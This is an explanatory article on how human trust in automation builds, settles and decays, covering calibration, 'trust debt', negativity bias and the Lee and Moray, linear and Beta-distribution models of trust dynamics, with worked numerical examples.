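# Trust in Automation as a Dynamic System: How Trust Builds, Settles, Breaks and Is Repaired

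## What does it mean to treat trust as a stock, and what is trust debt?

Trust in automation is a central subject of human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Automation means any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, from an autopilot or a factory pump controller to a chatbot that drafts a report. Most people don't fully understand such a system and can't watch everything it does, so they have to judge how much to depend on it. Sometimes they depend on it too much, and sometimes too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with examples of both. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits they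 could have brought.

A person's trust in a system rises when the system succeeds and falls when it fails. That trust affects how much the person uses and checks the system, which affects what they see it do next. Researchers who study this loop borrow their vocabulary from dynamics, the mathematics of quantities that change over time.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and much of the field uses this definition. The agent can be a human or a machine. Someone who already knows an answer is right, or who loses nothing if it is wrong, doesn't need to trust whatever produced it.

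Reliance is the behaviour of using the system or accepting its output. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, though other factors can interfere. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Someone facing a deadline may accept output they doubt. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that trust and reliance generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely. How often people accept a system's output is therefore an imperfect measure of their trust.

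In a much-cited definition, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) describe trust as a *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See object that this mixes the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and anything else that influences what people decide to do.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Let *p* stand for the system's reliability, the share of occasions on which it performs correctly, and *T* for the person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a graph of *T* against *p*, good calibration is the diagonal line. Overtrust is the area above the line, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is the area below it. Overtrust can lead to misuse, which is relying on automation where it does not merit reliance. Undertrust can lead to disuse, which is rejecting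 automation that would have helped. Misuse and disuse are terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), and both describe behaviour, so a person who never has occasion to use a system can overtrust it for years without misusing it.

Trust can be high without being well calibrated. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) simulated teams in several scenarios and found the highest trust in the one with unreliable robots, where teams succeeded at only 33.4 percent of their tasks. The scenario with the lowest trust had the highest productivity. The simulated people followed rules Kalluri wrote, so the result is not evidence about human behaviour, but it clearly distinguishes trust from calibration. Trust can also be well calibrated on average but wrong in detail, as when a driver judges a car's automation correctly as a whole but overtrusts one of its modes,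 which Lee and See call low functional specificity.

The choice between automatic and manual control depends on both trust in the system and self-confidence, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without it. As a first approximation, people compare the two and go with whichever is higher. An operator with trust of 0.8 and self-confidence of 0.9 runs the pump by hand, while a colleague with the same trust but self-confidence of 0.6 uses the automatic controller. Experiments by Lee and Moray (1994) with a simulated plant fit this pattern. In a study of a vehicle navigation aid that Lee and See also review, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who needed it less. Self-confidence can also be biased. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that drew on their own behaviour and performed exactly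 as well.

Two studies found the same relation with generative AI, though both results are correlations. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who were more confident in their own planning submitted answers less similar to the AI's advice, and those more confident in the AI submitted answers more similar to it. The coefficients were small (−0.03 and 0.02, on a similarity score from 0 to 1). In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), higher confidence in a first answer went with lower odds of switching to the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58, where 1 means no association).

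### Stocks, flows and settled levels

The water in a bathtub is a *stock*, a quantity that accumulates and drains. The water coming from the tap and the water leaving by the drain are *flows*. The current level depends on everything that has flowed in and out before, so you can't work it out just from how far the tap is open now.

If the tap runs steadily with the drain open, the water rises until it drains as fast as it flows in, because deeper water drains faster. The level then stays constant, say at 5 centimetres. This level is an *equilibrium*, and it is *stable* because the bath returns to it after a disturbance. Removing a bucketful of water slows the outflow until the level recovers, and adding a bucketful speeds up the outflow until the extra water has drained.

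If we now fit the drain with a plug on a light spring, the spring holds the plug open in shallow water, but once the water is 15 centimetres deep, its weight presses the plug shut. With the tap as before, the level still settles at 5 centimetres. If we open the tap much further, the water passes 15 centimetres, the plug closes, and the bath fills to the overflow hole near the rim. When we turn the tap back to its old setting, the water stays at the overflow hole. The same tap setting now has two stable levels, and only the bath's history determines which one it reaches. This is called *hysteresis*, which means that the effect of a change remains after conditions return to what they were.

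Treating trust as a stock means assuming that successes add to it, failures drain it, and most of it carries over from one day to the next. Lee and Moray found evidence for the carry-over. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. After a fault, trust declined over a number of trials and took time to recover. In the resulting equation, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues present it, trust on each trial is part of the previous trial's trust plus the effects of the plant's performance and of any fault. Lee and See call the carry-over "inertia".

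The plug matters more to the comparison than the tap because it makes the flow depend on the level. This dependence is called *feedback*, and reliance creates it for trust. A person who distrusts a system tends not to use it and so sees few of its successes, while a person who trusts it highly may check it less and so see few of its failures. Feedback alone can shape how trust changes over time. In the computer simulation in *Modeling trust dynamics in conversational AI*, trust in a chatbot rises and then levels off, even though nothing in the model requires the chatbot's performance to change.

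Writers on trust use "hysteresis" in different senses. Lee and See use it for a delayed response whose delay depends on the direction of the change, so trust might follow an improvement more slowly than a decline but would eventually catch up. In *Human Autonomy Teaming*, Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues propose a model closer to the behaviour of magnetic materials, in which trust becomes harder to shift the longer it has stayed at one level. The bath illustrates a stronger claim than either, because the water never returns by itself. This matters in practice because waiting is enough if trust is only delayed, but someone has to intervene if it has settled at a second stable level.

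### Trust debt, trust deficit and relationship equity

"Trust debt" has no settled scholarly definition, and people use it in nearly opposite ways. Some informal writers on software use it to mean a weariness that builds up over repeated failures. For example, a writing assistant makes so many irrelevant suggestions that its user stops reading them, and the user doesn't notice when a later version fixes the problem. The blog post *Tech Tuesday* (2025) defines trust debt as measurable drift between how a system performs and how its users believe it performs. Such drift could mean too much trust or too little, but the post's warning signs include abandoned tasks and frequent undoing, which point to too little.

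The research literature has a closer match for the opposite sense. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use "calibration debt" for a growing mismatch between actual reliance and independently warranted reliance. The warrant must be independent because a user's satisfaction with a system does not by itself justify relying on it. They argue that a run of satisfactory uses can raise reliance faster than the evidence justifies, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct it. The paper is a perspective piece, and its graph of the widening gap illustrates the idea without using data.

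Trust debt from here on has this second sense: trust or reliance beyond what the system's reliability warrants. The weariness that follows failures is a trust deficit. In the models the two are the two signs of one difference:

- trust debt = *T* − *p*, when trust is higher than reliability;
- trust deficit = *p* − *T*, when trust is lower than reliability.

For a system that is right 80 percent of the time, a user with trust of 0.95 has a debt of 0.15, and a user with trust of 0.5 has a deficit of 0.3. Kasneci and Kasneci measure their gap in reliance, while in the models it is measured in trust. The two measures agree as long as trust determines reliance, but differ when something else does, such as an employer requiring staff to use the system.

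Relationship equity is a different kind of quantity from trust debt, though it sounds like its opposite. de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, introduced the term for an emotional resource that predicts the goodwill between two actors, in their case a person and a robot. It accumulates over the whole history of the relationship, in what they call a relationship equity bank. Good experiences add to it and bad ones reduce it, and either party can also change it deliberately, for example by apologising. The balance affects how a person interprets the next event. A violation of trust may have little effect when equity is strongly positive, but even a small one may do serious damage when equity is negative.

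That definition doesn't refer to the robot's reliability. A person can have a large store of goodwill towards a machine and still judge its abilities exactly, in which case there is no debt. Goodwill could also help to preserve a debt. If a machine becomes less reliable and its user forgives each failure, trust stays the same while *p* falls. De Visser and colleagues offered the idea as a theory with propositions to test, and deliberately left open how to measure trust.

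### How far the word "debt" fits

The debt metaphor fits because excess trust creates a liability that stays hidden until something fails. Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time and its user expects 99 percent. If the user accepts 1,000 outputs without checking them, they expect 10 errors but get about 100. The 90 or so extra errors stay in the finished work and do no harm until one of them matters. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* spent a day with this kind of hidden liability.

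*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) builds the same delay into an economic model. Meng defines cognitive debt as the stock of work that people have produced with AI and could not reproduce, verify or correct on their own. Meng assumes that this debt does not affect output in normal periods. Under stress, such as an outage or a problem beyond the AI's ability, output falls in proportion to the debt multiplied by the severity of the shock. The assumption that the debt has no effect until there is stress is a reasonable one to carry over to trust.

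This kind of debt also requires an act of reliance. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) makes this point about research done with AI, where verification debt is the checking still outstanding before anyone can rely on a result. Delaying the checks does not create debt by itself. An unchecked idea is harmless while everyone treats it as provisional, but it becomes a liability when someone bases a later claim or decision on it. Likewise, people who think highly of a system are not exposed to its errors until they act on its output.

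In other respects, the word "debt" is misleading. Trust debt has no creditor and no due date, so a lucky user may never suffer from excess trust. In *AI Debt*, an article on the hidden downsides of generative AI, the debt has a principal, an interest rate, a debtor and often a different person who bears the burden. Only the last of these applies easily to trust debt, since a ship's passengers run aground along with the crew that trusted its automation too much. Trust debt can also change without any action by the user. If an update raises the system's reliability from 0.8 to 0.95, a user whose trust is 0.95 is no longer in debt, while an update that lowers reliability puts a perfectly calibrated user into debt.

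Checking everything is not the remedy either. Celik and Al-Hashimi concede that exhaustive verification would bring research to a halt, and Lee and See note that relying on imperfect automation can be the right choice, even though it will sometimes be wrong, because monitoring also takes effort. A user who expects one error in ten, gets that rate and accepts it has no trust debt.

Subtracting *p* from *T* makes sense only if trust is an expected success rate, such as the answer to "how many of the next 100 outputs will be correct?" Most trust ratings don't measure this. A 7 on Lee and Moray's ten-point scale does not mean that the operator expects the plant to work 70 percent of the time, and trust as an attitude may include more than a forecast, such as whether the operator understands the machine and what they think its designers intended. Reliability is also an incomplete standard, because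 a 90 percent success rate may justify relying on film recommendations without checking them, but not on drug doses. With ordinary ratings, a researcher can still establish that trust rose while reliability stayed the same, or that two people trust one system differently. But without a common scale for trust and reliability, the researcher can't determine the size of a trust debt, and sometimes can't tell whether one exists.

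## How much does one success or one failure change trust?

Trust ratings can show how far trust moves after each event, even if they don't forecast a success rate, as long as people give them often enough. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) point out in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that most researchers instead hand out a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Two people can then give the same score even though one has been gaining trust throughout the session and the other losing it. Fewer experiments have asked for a rating after every trial, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of a single success or failure.

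### The pasteurisation plant and its equation

In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with the simulated pasteurisation plant, participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. A pump failed to respond accurately at trials 26 and 40 of 60. According to Yang and colleagues, trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply at the two faults.

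Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings using time-series analysis, a set of statistical methods for data in which each observation may depend on earlier ones. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapts the equation to fighter pilots, give the fitted coefficients. With the products multiplied out, the equation is:

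trust = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance − 0.013 × previous performance

"Previous" means one trial earlier. The terms have these meanings:

- Trust is the operator's rating from 1 to 10.
- Fault is a code for how far the pump strayed from its setting: 1 for 15 percent, 2 for 20 percent, 3 for 30 percent and 4 for 35 percent.
- Performance is what the operator and the plant achieved together, as a percentage of the best possible result.

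The full model also has a random term for everything else that affects the rating. Because fault and performance are separate terms, the equation predicts that operators will lose some trust in a faulty pump even if they compensate for the fault and keep output high.

The coefficient on previous trust measures inertia. If trust falls one point below its usual level, it is still 0.57 of a point below after one trial, 0.32 after two and 0.19 after three. Trust recovers faster than this from a brief fault, because the previous-fault term has the opposite sign to the fault term and restores part of the loss on the next trial. If trust is steady at 8 and the pump strays by 30 percent for a single trial without affecting output, the equation predicts that trust will fall to 5.8, then rise to 7.6, 7.8 and 7.9 over the next three trials. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling from 5.8 towards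 4.9.

Lee and Moray also tried including trials before the last one, but Raeth and Reising explain that this did not improve the fit. Previous trust already reflects those earlier trials, so once the equation includes the last trial, older ones add nothing detectable, even if operators still remember them. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) compared one-lag and two-lag models for people supervising an autonomous system and likewise concluded that a single lag was a reasonable approximation.

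The coefficients may not apply outside that plant. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model requires the plant's own measures of fault and performance, and that it doesn't explain why trust should be a weighted sum of them. A weighted sum can also exceed the maximum rating of 10. With no faults and performance held at 100 percent, the equation settles at 11.4. Guo and Yang, in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), note that researchers who use linear models like this one have to truncate out-of-range predictions.

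The equation also has no term for a success. Successes raise trust only through performance, so the equation doesn't show how many successes make up for one failure.

### Step sizes in a memory task

Yang and colleagues used the same scale to measure how trust changed after successes and after failures. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they chose which of two pictures they recognised, and then an automated aid recommended one. They made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and marked their trust on a line scored from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it failed.

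Six combinations of first choice, advice and final choice occurred often enough to analyse:

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

On the models' 0-to-1 scale, the success step *a* is therefore between 0.012 and 0.019, and the failure step *b* is between 0.037 and 0.050. The fairest comparisons are between rows that differ only in the aid's advice. A failure moved trust 2.6 times as far as a success when the person was wrong both times, and 3.1 times as far when the person was right both times, so it took about three successes to make up for one failure.

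The tendency for a failure to change trust more than a success does is called negativity bias. Earlier studies had found it when failures were rare, and Yang and colleagues found that it persists when the aid is wrong in 12 of 40 trials. The aid's overall reliability did not significantly affect how much each success or failure changed trust, so they conclude that people ended up trusting the more reliable aids more because those aids failed less often.

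The table also shows that people judged the aid by how their own choice turned out, as well as by whether the aid was right. When their first choice was correct and the aid recommended the other picture, they lost 3.7 points of trust if they kept their choice and 5.0 if they switched and got the answer wrong, even though the aid had made the same mistake. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*, judging a decision by how things turned out. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with two patients whom a clinical system wrongly classes as being at very low risk of colon cancer. One insists on an examination anyway and has the polyps removed in time, while the other can't afford one and develops cancer. The system is equally wrong about both, but the second patient has more reason to feel let down.

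Part of the gap between 3.7 and 5.0 may exist because participants chose whether to follow the aid, and they may have followed it more often when their trust was already high and had further to fall. There was no clear outcome bias after correct advice. Trust rose by 1.9 points when the final answer was right and 1.6 when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that people gave the aid too little credit for good results because they wanted some of the credit themselves.

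They also found a *contrast effect*, meaning that people judged the aid against their own performance. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the person's first choice had been wrong, but by only 1.2 when it had been right. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the first choice had been right (5.0 points) than when it had been wrong (4.2), although this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Someone who is good at a task would therefore gain trust in an aid more slowly than a beginner using the same aid. This complicates the simple comparison of trust with self-confidence, because a person's ability affects both their self-confidence and how their trust grows.

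Yang and colleagues class the contrast effect as a bias, but it could also be a sensible inference. If the person recognised a picture unaided, it was probably easy, so the aid's success with it is weak evidence of skill and its failure is strong evidence of poor skill. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues, in which operators lost more trust when automation failed on easy tasks than when it failed on hard ones.

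### Feedback loops and first failures

*AutoCAMS* is a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system in which the operator has to find and repair faults such as leaking valves. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave operators an automated aid that diagnosed the faults. In the experiment on trust, the aid worked correctly 20 times and failed once or twice, and participants rated their trust five times during the experiment. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, trust fell sharply after the failures.

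Manzey and colleagues had expected people's experience with the aid to shape, through feedback loops, both their trust and how carefully they checked its diagnoses. They concluded that successes start a positive loop and failures a negative one, and that failures have the stronger effect. Because there were only five ratings, the change from one to the next can cover several successes. The experiment therefore confirms that failures have the stronger effect, but it doesn't measure how much a single success or failure changes trust. In *Misuse of automation*, a companion paper on the same kind of task, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with the aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures had the stronger effects there too.

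The order of failures also matters. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) showed people a recorded drive in a simulated self-driving car and asked them to rate their trust after each of ten intersections. At most intersections the car slowed smoothly, starting more than 60 metres before the stop line. At a few it braked hard in the last 25 metres, which the researchers counted as a failure. In one version of the drive, the car braked hard at intersections 6 and 10. Average trust started at about 77 out of 100, rose over the first five intersections, and fell much further at the first failure than at the second. Between the failures, trust recovered more slowly than it had grown at the start.

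Some writers put a number on negativity bias, saying that a failure changes trust about 1.5 times as much as a success. Kalluri uses this figure in the simulation of human-robot teams and credits it to *Evolving Trust in Robots*, a 2021 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many earlier ones) by Hancock and colleagues. The ratio doesn't appear in the abstract of the meta-analysis, which describes a search for the human, robot and contextual factors that affect trust. The benchmark results that Kalluri tabulates from it are correlations, such as 0.60 between a robot's performance and people's trust in it, and these can't show how far one failure moves trust compared with one success. Kalluri also gives two different sizes for the meta-analysis, 69 studies in one place and 142 in another.

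The figure of 1.5 is therefore best treated as a modelling assumption. Yang and colleagues' ratio of about 3 has a clearer origin, but it comes from one memory task with mostly young adults, and other tasks may give different ratios.

Trust can rise overall even when a failure lowers it much more than a success raises it, because successes are usually more common. In Kalluri's simulation, each failure counted for more than each success, but the total trust lost in each scenario was 7 to 55 percent of the total gained.

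### Different people, different steps

The size of a step can vary widely between people. In Yang and colleagues' table, when the person was right both times and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 3.7 points on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary around the mean) of 4.4. Some participants must have reacted very little to the aid's mistakes while others reacted strongly. Scores on a questionnaire about people's general readiness to trust automation did not predict the size of their steps, but those who scored higher ended the experiment with more trust.

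Several studies have sorted people by how their trust changes. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, describe three types:

- *Bayesian decision makers* adjust their trust roughly as the evidence warrants.
- *Oscillators* swing widely between high and low trust.
- *Disbelievers* keep their trust low.

In their experiment, disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others and expected less of the robot, while oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) found the same three types among 130 people: 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. All three types appeared at every level of reliability tested, so making a system more reliable does not turn everyone into a Bayesian decision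 maker. Disbelievers still trust a very reliable system too little, despite its record.

Liu and colleagues divided their drivers into only two groups, "confident" and "skeptical." Confident drivers started with more trust than skeptical drivers, lost it more slowly when the car braked badly, and had more of it during recovery. Separate models for the two groups predicted trust better than one model for everybody. The number of types is less certain, because the 2024 study used k-means, which divides any set of data into as many groups as the researcher requests, even if people vary along a continuum.

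Individual differences affect behaviour as well as ratings. The doctoral thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes two experiments in which a model of how operators used automatic controllers had to include each operator's personal bias as well as trust and self-confidence. These biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

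### Is negativity bias irrational?

"Negativity bias" means that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. Despite the word "bias", this difference isn't necessarily unreasonable. To judge whether it is, we need to know how much trust would change in someone who weighed every outcome equally.

Suppose a user estimates a system's reliability by counting, and has seen 8 successes in 10 uses. The estimate is 0.80. If the next use succeeds, the estimate rises to 9/11, or 0.82. If it fails, the estimate falls to 8/11, or 0.73. The failure moves the estimate four times as far as the success, although the user gave both the same weight. In general, if the current estimate is *T*, a failure moves it *T*/(1 − *T*) times as far as a success. This ratio is 1 when *T* is 0.5, 3 when it is 0.75 and 9 when it is 0.9. Researchers use a version of this count, the Beta-Binomial model, that also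 includes what the person believed at the start. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses it as the standard for judging how people revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy.

This arithmetic predicts a ratio of about 3, as in the memory task, for someone whose trust is 0.75. Mean trust at the end of that experiment ranged from 57 to 82 out of 100 across the three groups, and counting predicts ratios between 1.3 and 4.4 at those levels. The observed asymmetry is therefore no greater than we would expect without any bias.

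The match could be a coincidence, because participants rated how much they trusted the aid, not how often they expected it to be right. Also, if people were simply counting, the ratio should have been much higher for the aid that was right 90 percent of the time than for the one that was right 70 percent, but Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the steps. This is weak evidence against counting, because they chose their sample size to detect only large effects.

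Counting also helps explain why the first failure in the driving study reduced trust the most. Trust was near its highest at that point, so it had the most room to fall. The failure was also the first sign that the car could brake badly, and later failures could only confirm this.

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) provides the best evidence that people weigh outcomes by how informative they are. Over 50 trials, each of 200 participants judged whether an AI's answer was right, using only the AI's reported confidence. The AI was right half the time in every condition, so failures were no rarer than successes. It was overconfident relative to its accuracy for some participants and underconfident for others.

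Li and Steyvers then fitted a learning model in which each outcome changes a person's beliefs in proportion to how surprising it is:

change in baseline trust = learning rate × (outcome − expected accuracy)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. A similar rule updates the person's sensitivity to the AI's reported confidence. Both rules have separate learning rates for right and wrong answers. The formula already accounts for how surprising each outcome is, so someone who treated right and wrong answers alike would have equal rates. People's rates were higher for wrong answers than for right ones with the overconfident AI, and lower with the underconfident one.

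A fixed tendency to overreact to failure would not reverse in this way. The reversal makes sense if people are learning from the most informative events, which are wrong answers that sound sure from an overconfident AI and right answers that sound unsure from an underconfident one. People learned well, raising their accuracy from 55 to 87 percent with the overconfident AI and from 62 to 88 percent with the underconfident one. But each correct judgement earned them only one cent, so the study provides little evidence about how people react to failures that hurt them.

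The harm from a failure can be a good reason to use a system less, even if it is no reason to think the system fails more often. A driver who gives up an automated feature after a near miss may believe it works 99 times in 100 and still decide this is not good enough. Raeth and Reising quote Riley (1994), who suggested that people rely less on automation when errors could have severe consequences and the automation has already proved unreliable. A trust rating may reflect both a person's estimate of reliability and their concern about the consequences of failure. If so, comparing ratings with reliability alone will make failures seem to affect trust too much.

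Outcome bias is harder to defend, because an aid that gives wrong advice has shown the same weakness whether or not its user notices in time. Yang and colleagues found that people partly forgive an error that does no harm, a result they call disconcerting. People who judge a system this way will learn too little from its near misses, and may overrate a system whose mistakes someone else keeps catching.

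## Where does trust settle if reliability stays the same?

Suppose a system succeeds 90 percent of the time, month after month, and its user sees every result. The user's trust will keep rising with each success and falling with each failure, but its average level can stop changing. Where the average settles depends on the system's reliability and on how strongly the user reacts to successes and to failures.

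### A balance between successes and failures

The simplest rule makes each step depend on how much room trust has to move:

- after a success, trust rises by *a*(1 − *T*), a fraction *a* of the distance to full trust;
- after an observed failure, trust falls by *bT*, a fraction *b* of current trust.

In this rule *a* and *b* are fractions, whereas the step sizes from the memory task were whole changes in trust. Using fractions keeps *T* between 0 and 1. If the system succeeds with probability *p*, the average effect of one use is:

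expected change = *pa*(1 − *T*) − (1 − *p*)*bT*

As trust rises, successes have less to add and failures have more to take away. The two effects cancel at the equilibrium, written *T*\*:

*T*\* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Trust rises when it is below *T*\*, because successes then add more on average than failures remove, and it falls when it is above *T*\*. The equilibrium is therefore stable. It is also the only one, because expected change plotted against *T* is a sloping straight line, which can cross zero only once.

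With the invented values *p* = 0.9, *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.20, *T*\* is 0.045/0.065, or about 0.69. Each use closes 6.5 percent of the remaining distance to equilibrium on average, so the distance halves in about 10 uses. A failure at equilibrium lowers trust from 0.69 to 0.55, and trust then needs 8 successes in a row to recover. Because this system fails about once in ten uses, the next failure often comes around the time trust has recovered.

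When *a* and *b* are equal, the formula reduces to *T*\* = *p*, and trust is perfectly calibrated on average. The whole gap between 0.69 and 0.90 therefore comes from weighting failures four times as heavily as successes. Negativity bias of this kind is enough to produce lasting undertrust, and more experience doesn't cure it, because the user is already where experience leads. With the same *a* and *b*, other levels of reliability give these results:

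| Reliability | Settled trust | Trust deficit | Uses to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 13 |

The deficit is largest for mediocre systems and almost disappears for excellent ones, which rarely give the bias anything to work on.

Even after a user's trust settles, it is seldom exactly at *T*\*. At 90 percent reliability, the rule gives trust an average of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.13. A lucky run can also push trust into debt for a while. Starting from equilibrium, 22 successes in a row lift trust just above 0.90, and the next 22 uses have about a 10 percent chance of all succeeding.

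The fourfold weighting is probably too strong for the memory task that Yang and colleagues ran. If people's trust was about 0.7 when they reacted, their average changes correspond to an *a* of 0.04 to 0.05 and a *b* of 0.05 to 0.06. With those values, trust in a 90 percent reliable aid would settle between 0.87 and 0.89, too little below the aid's reliability to matter much.

Once trust has settled, each failure lowers it on average by as much as all the successes between failures raise it. At 90 percent reliability, there are nine successes for every failure, so one failure lowers trust on average nine times as much as one success raises it, whatever the values of *a* and *b*.

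The failure step *b* can be smaller than the success step *a*. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers, the learning rates for baseline trust were 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones when the AI was overconfident. When it was underconfident, they were 0.14 after wrong answers and 0.51 after right ones. If we put these rates into the simple rule with the experiment's 50 percent reliability, trust settles at 0.39 with the overconfident AI and 0.78 with the underconfident one. The second figure is 0.28 above the AI's reliability, a trust debt that comes from reacting more strongly to successes. These figures are not predictions for the participants, who also used the AI's stated confidence to judge each answer.

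The formula is a special case of a theorem proved in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025). If someone learns the value of a repeated gamble and gives good and bad surprises different weights, their estimate converges to an *expectile*, a kind of average that weights results above and below it unequally. When the only possible results are 1 and 0, the expectile is *T*\*.

### Linear rules

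Researchers have published several kinds of model that they fitted to real ratings. The oldest are first-order linear rules, in which trust is a weighted sum of its last value and some new input. Gao and Lee (2006) proposed a clear example, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues present in this form, apart from a random term:

trust = (1 − *s*) × previous trust + *s* × believed capability of the automation

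If believed capability stays constant, trust settles at that value. If believed capability is 1 after each success and 0 after each failure, the rule becomes the simple rule with *a* = *b* = *s*, and trust settles at *p*.

Under a linear rule, trust settles if the weight on previous trust is between −1 and 1, because disturbances then fade. If the weight is exactly 1, they last for ever, and if it is larger, they grow. The weight in Lee and Moray's pasteurisation equation is 0.57, well within the range for settling. In their equation, each extra percentage point of sustained performance raises settled trust by 0.11 on the ten-point scale, and each step up in the severity of a continuing fault lowers it by about 1.0.

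A model that Akash and colleagues published in 2017 adds two more influences. One is cumulative trust, a running average of past trust, and the other is an expectation that the person brings to the system and never revises. On each trial, trust moves part of the way towards recent experience, cumulative trust and the fixed expectation. Setting the changes to zero shows where it settles:

settled trust = (experience weight × experience + expectation weight × expectation) / (experience weight + expectation weight)

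Expectation affects where trust settles, while cumulative trust affects only how fast. If experience has three times the weight of expectation, a person who expects 0.5 from a 90 percent reliable system settles at 0.80, and one who expects perfection settles at 0.925. A preconception can therefore keep trust below the system's reliability (a deficit) or slightly above it (a debt), even without negativity bias.

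Some linear rules have no equilibrium. In OPTIMo, a model by Xu and Dudek (2015), previous trust has a weight of 1. If a robot's performance is steady, expected trust rises or falls by the same amount at every step until it reaches one end of the scale, unless the other terms cancel out.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang's model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* treats trust as accumulated evidence. It represents trust by a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. A success adds a weight *w*ₛ to α, and a failure adds a weight *w*f to β. Predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

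trust = α / (α + β)

Over many uses the starting values of α and β become negligible. If *r* is the system's reliability, trust approaches:

*r* *w*ₛ / (*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*f)

This is *T*\* again, with the two weights in place of *a* and *b*. Trust approaches it differently, because the same event moves trust less as evidence builds up. Suppose α starts at 3 and β at 1, so trust is 0.75. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 4 to β. A failure on the first use cuts trust to 0.38. After 90 successes and 10 failures, trust is 0.69, and one more failure lowers it only to 0.67.

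The Beta model is algebraically equivalent to the simple rule with an *a* and a *b* that shrink at every use. The fraction is *w*ₛ / (α + β + *w*ₛ) for a success and *w*f / (α + β + *w*f) for a failure. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) proves that, when the weights are equal, a learner who updates a Beta distribution makes the same decisions as one who corrects a running estimate by a changing fraction of each error.

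Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. The drones detected threats with 70, 80 or 90 percent reliability. For each person, Guo and Yang estimated typical values for the model from the other 38 people, then adjusted it using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The model's root-mean-square error, a measure of how far its predictions typically were from the actual ratings, was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale. Simplified versions of Lee and Moray's model and OPTIMo, which also used only the drones' performance, had errors of 0.101 and 0.139.

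The Beta model was more accurate when people rated their trust more often. Its error fell to 0.059 with a new rating every 2 trials and rose to 0.085 with one every 25. The error of 0.072 therefore doesn't show how well the model would predict trust from the drones' record alone, because the person's ratings regularly corrected the forecast.

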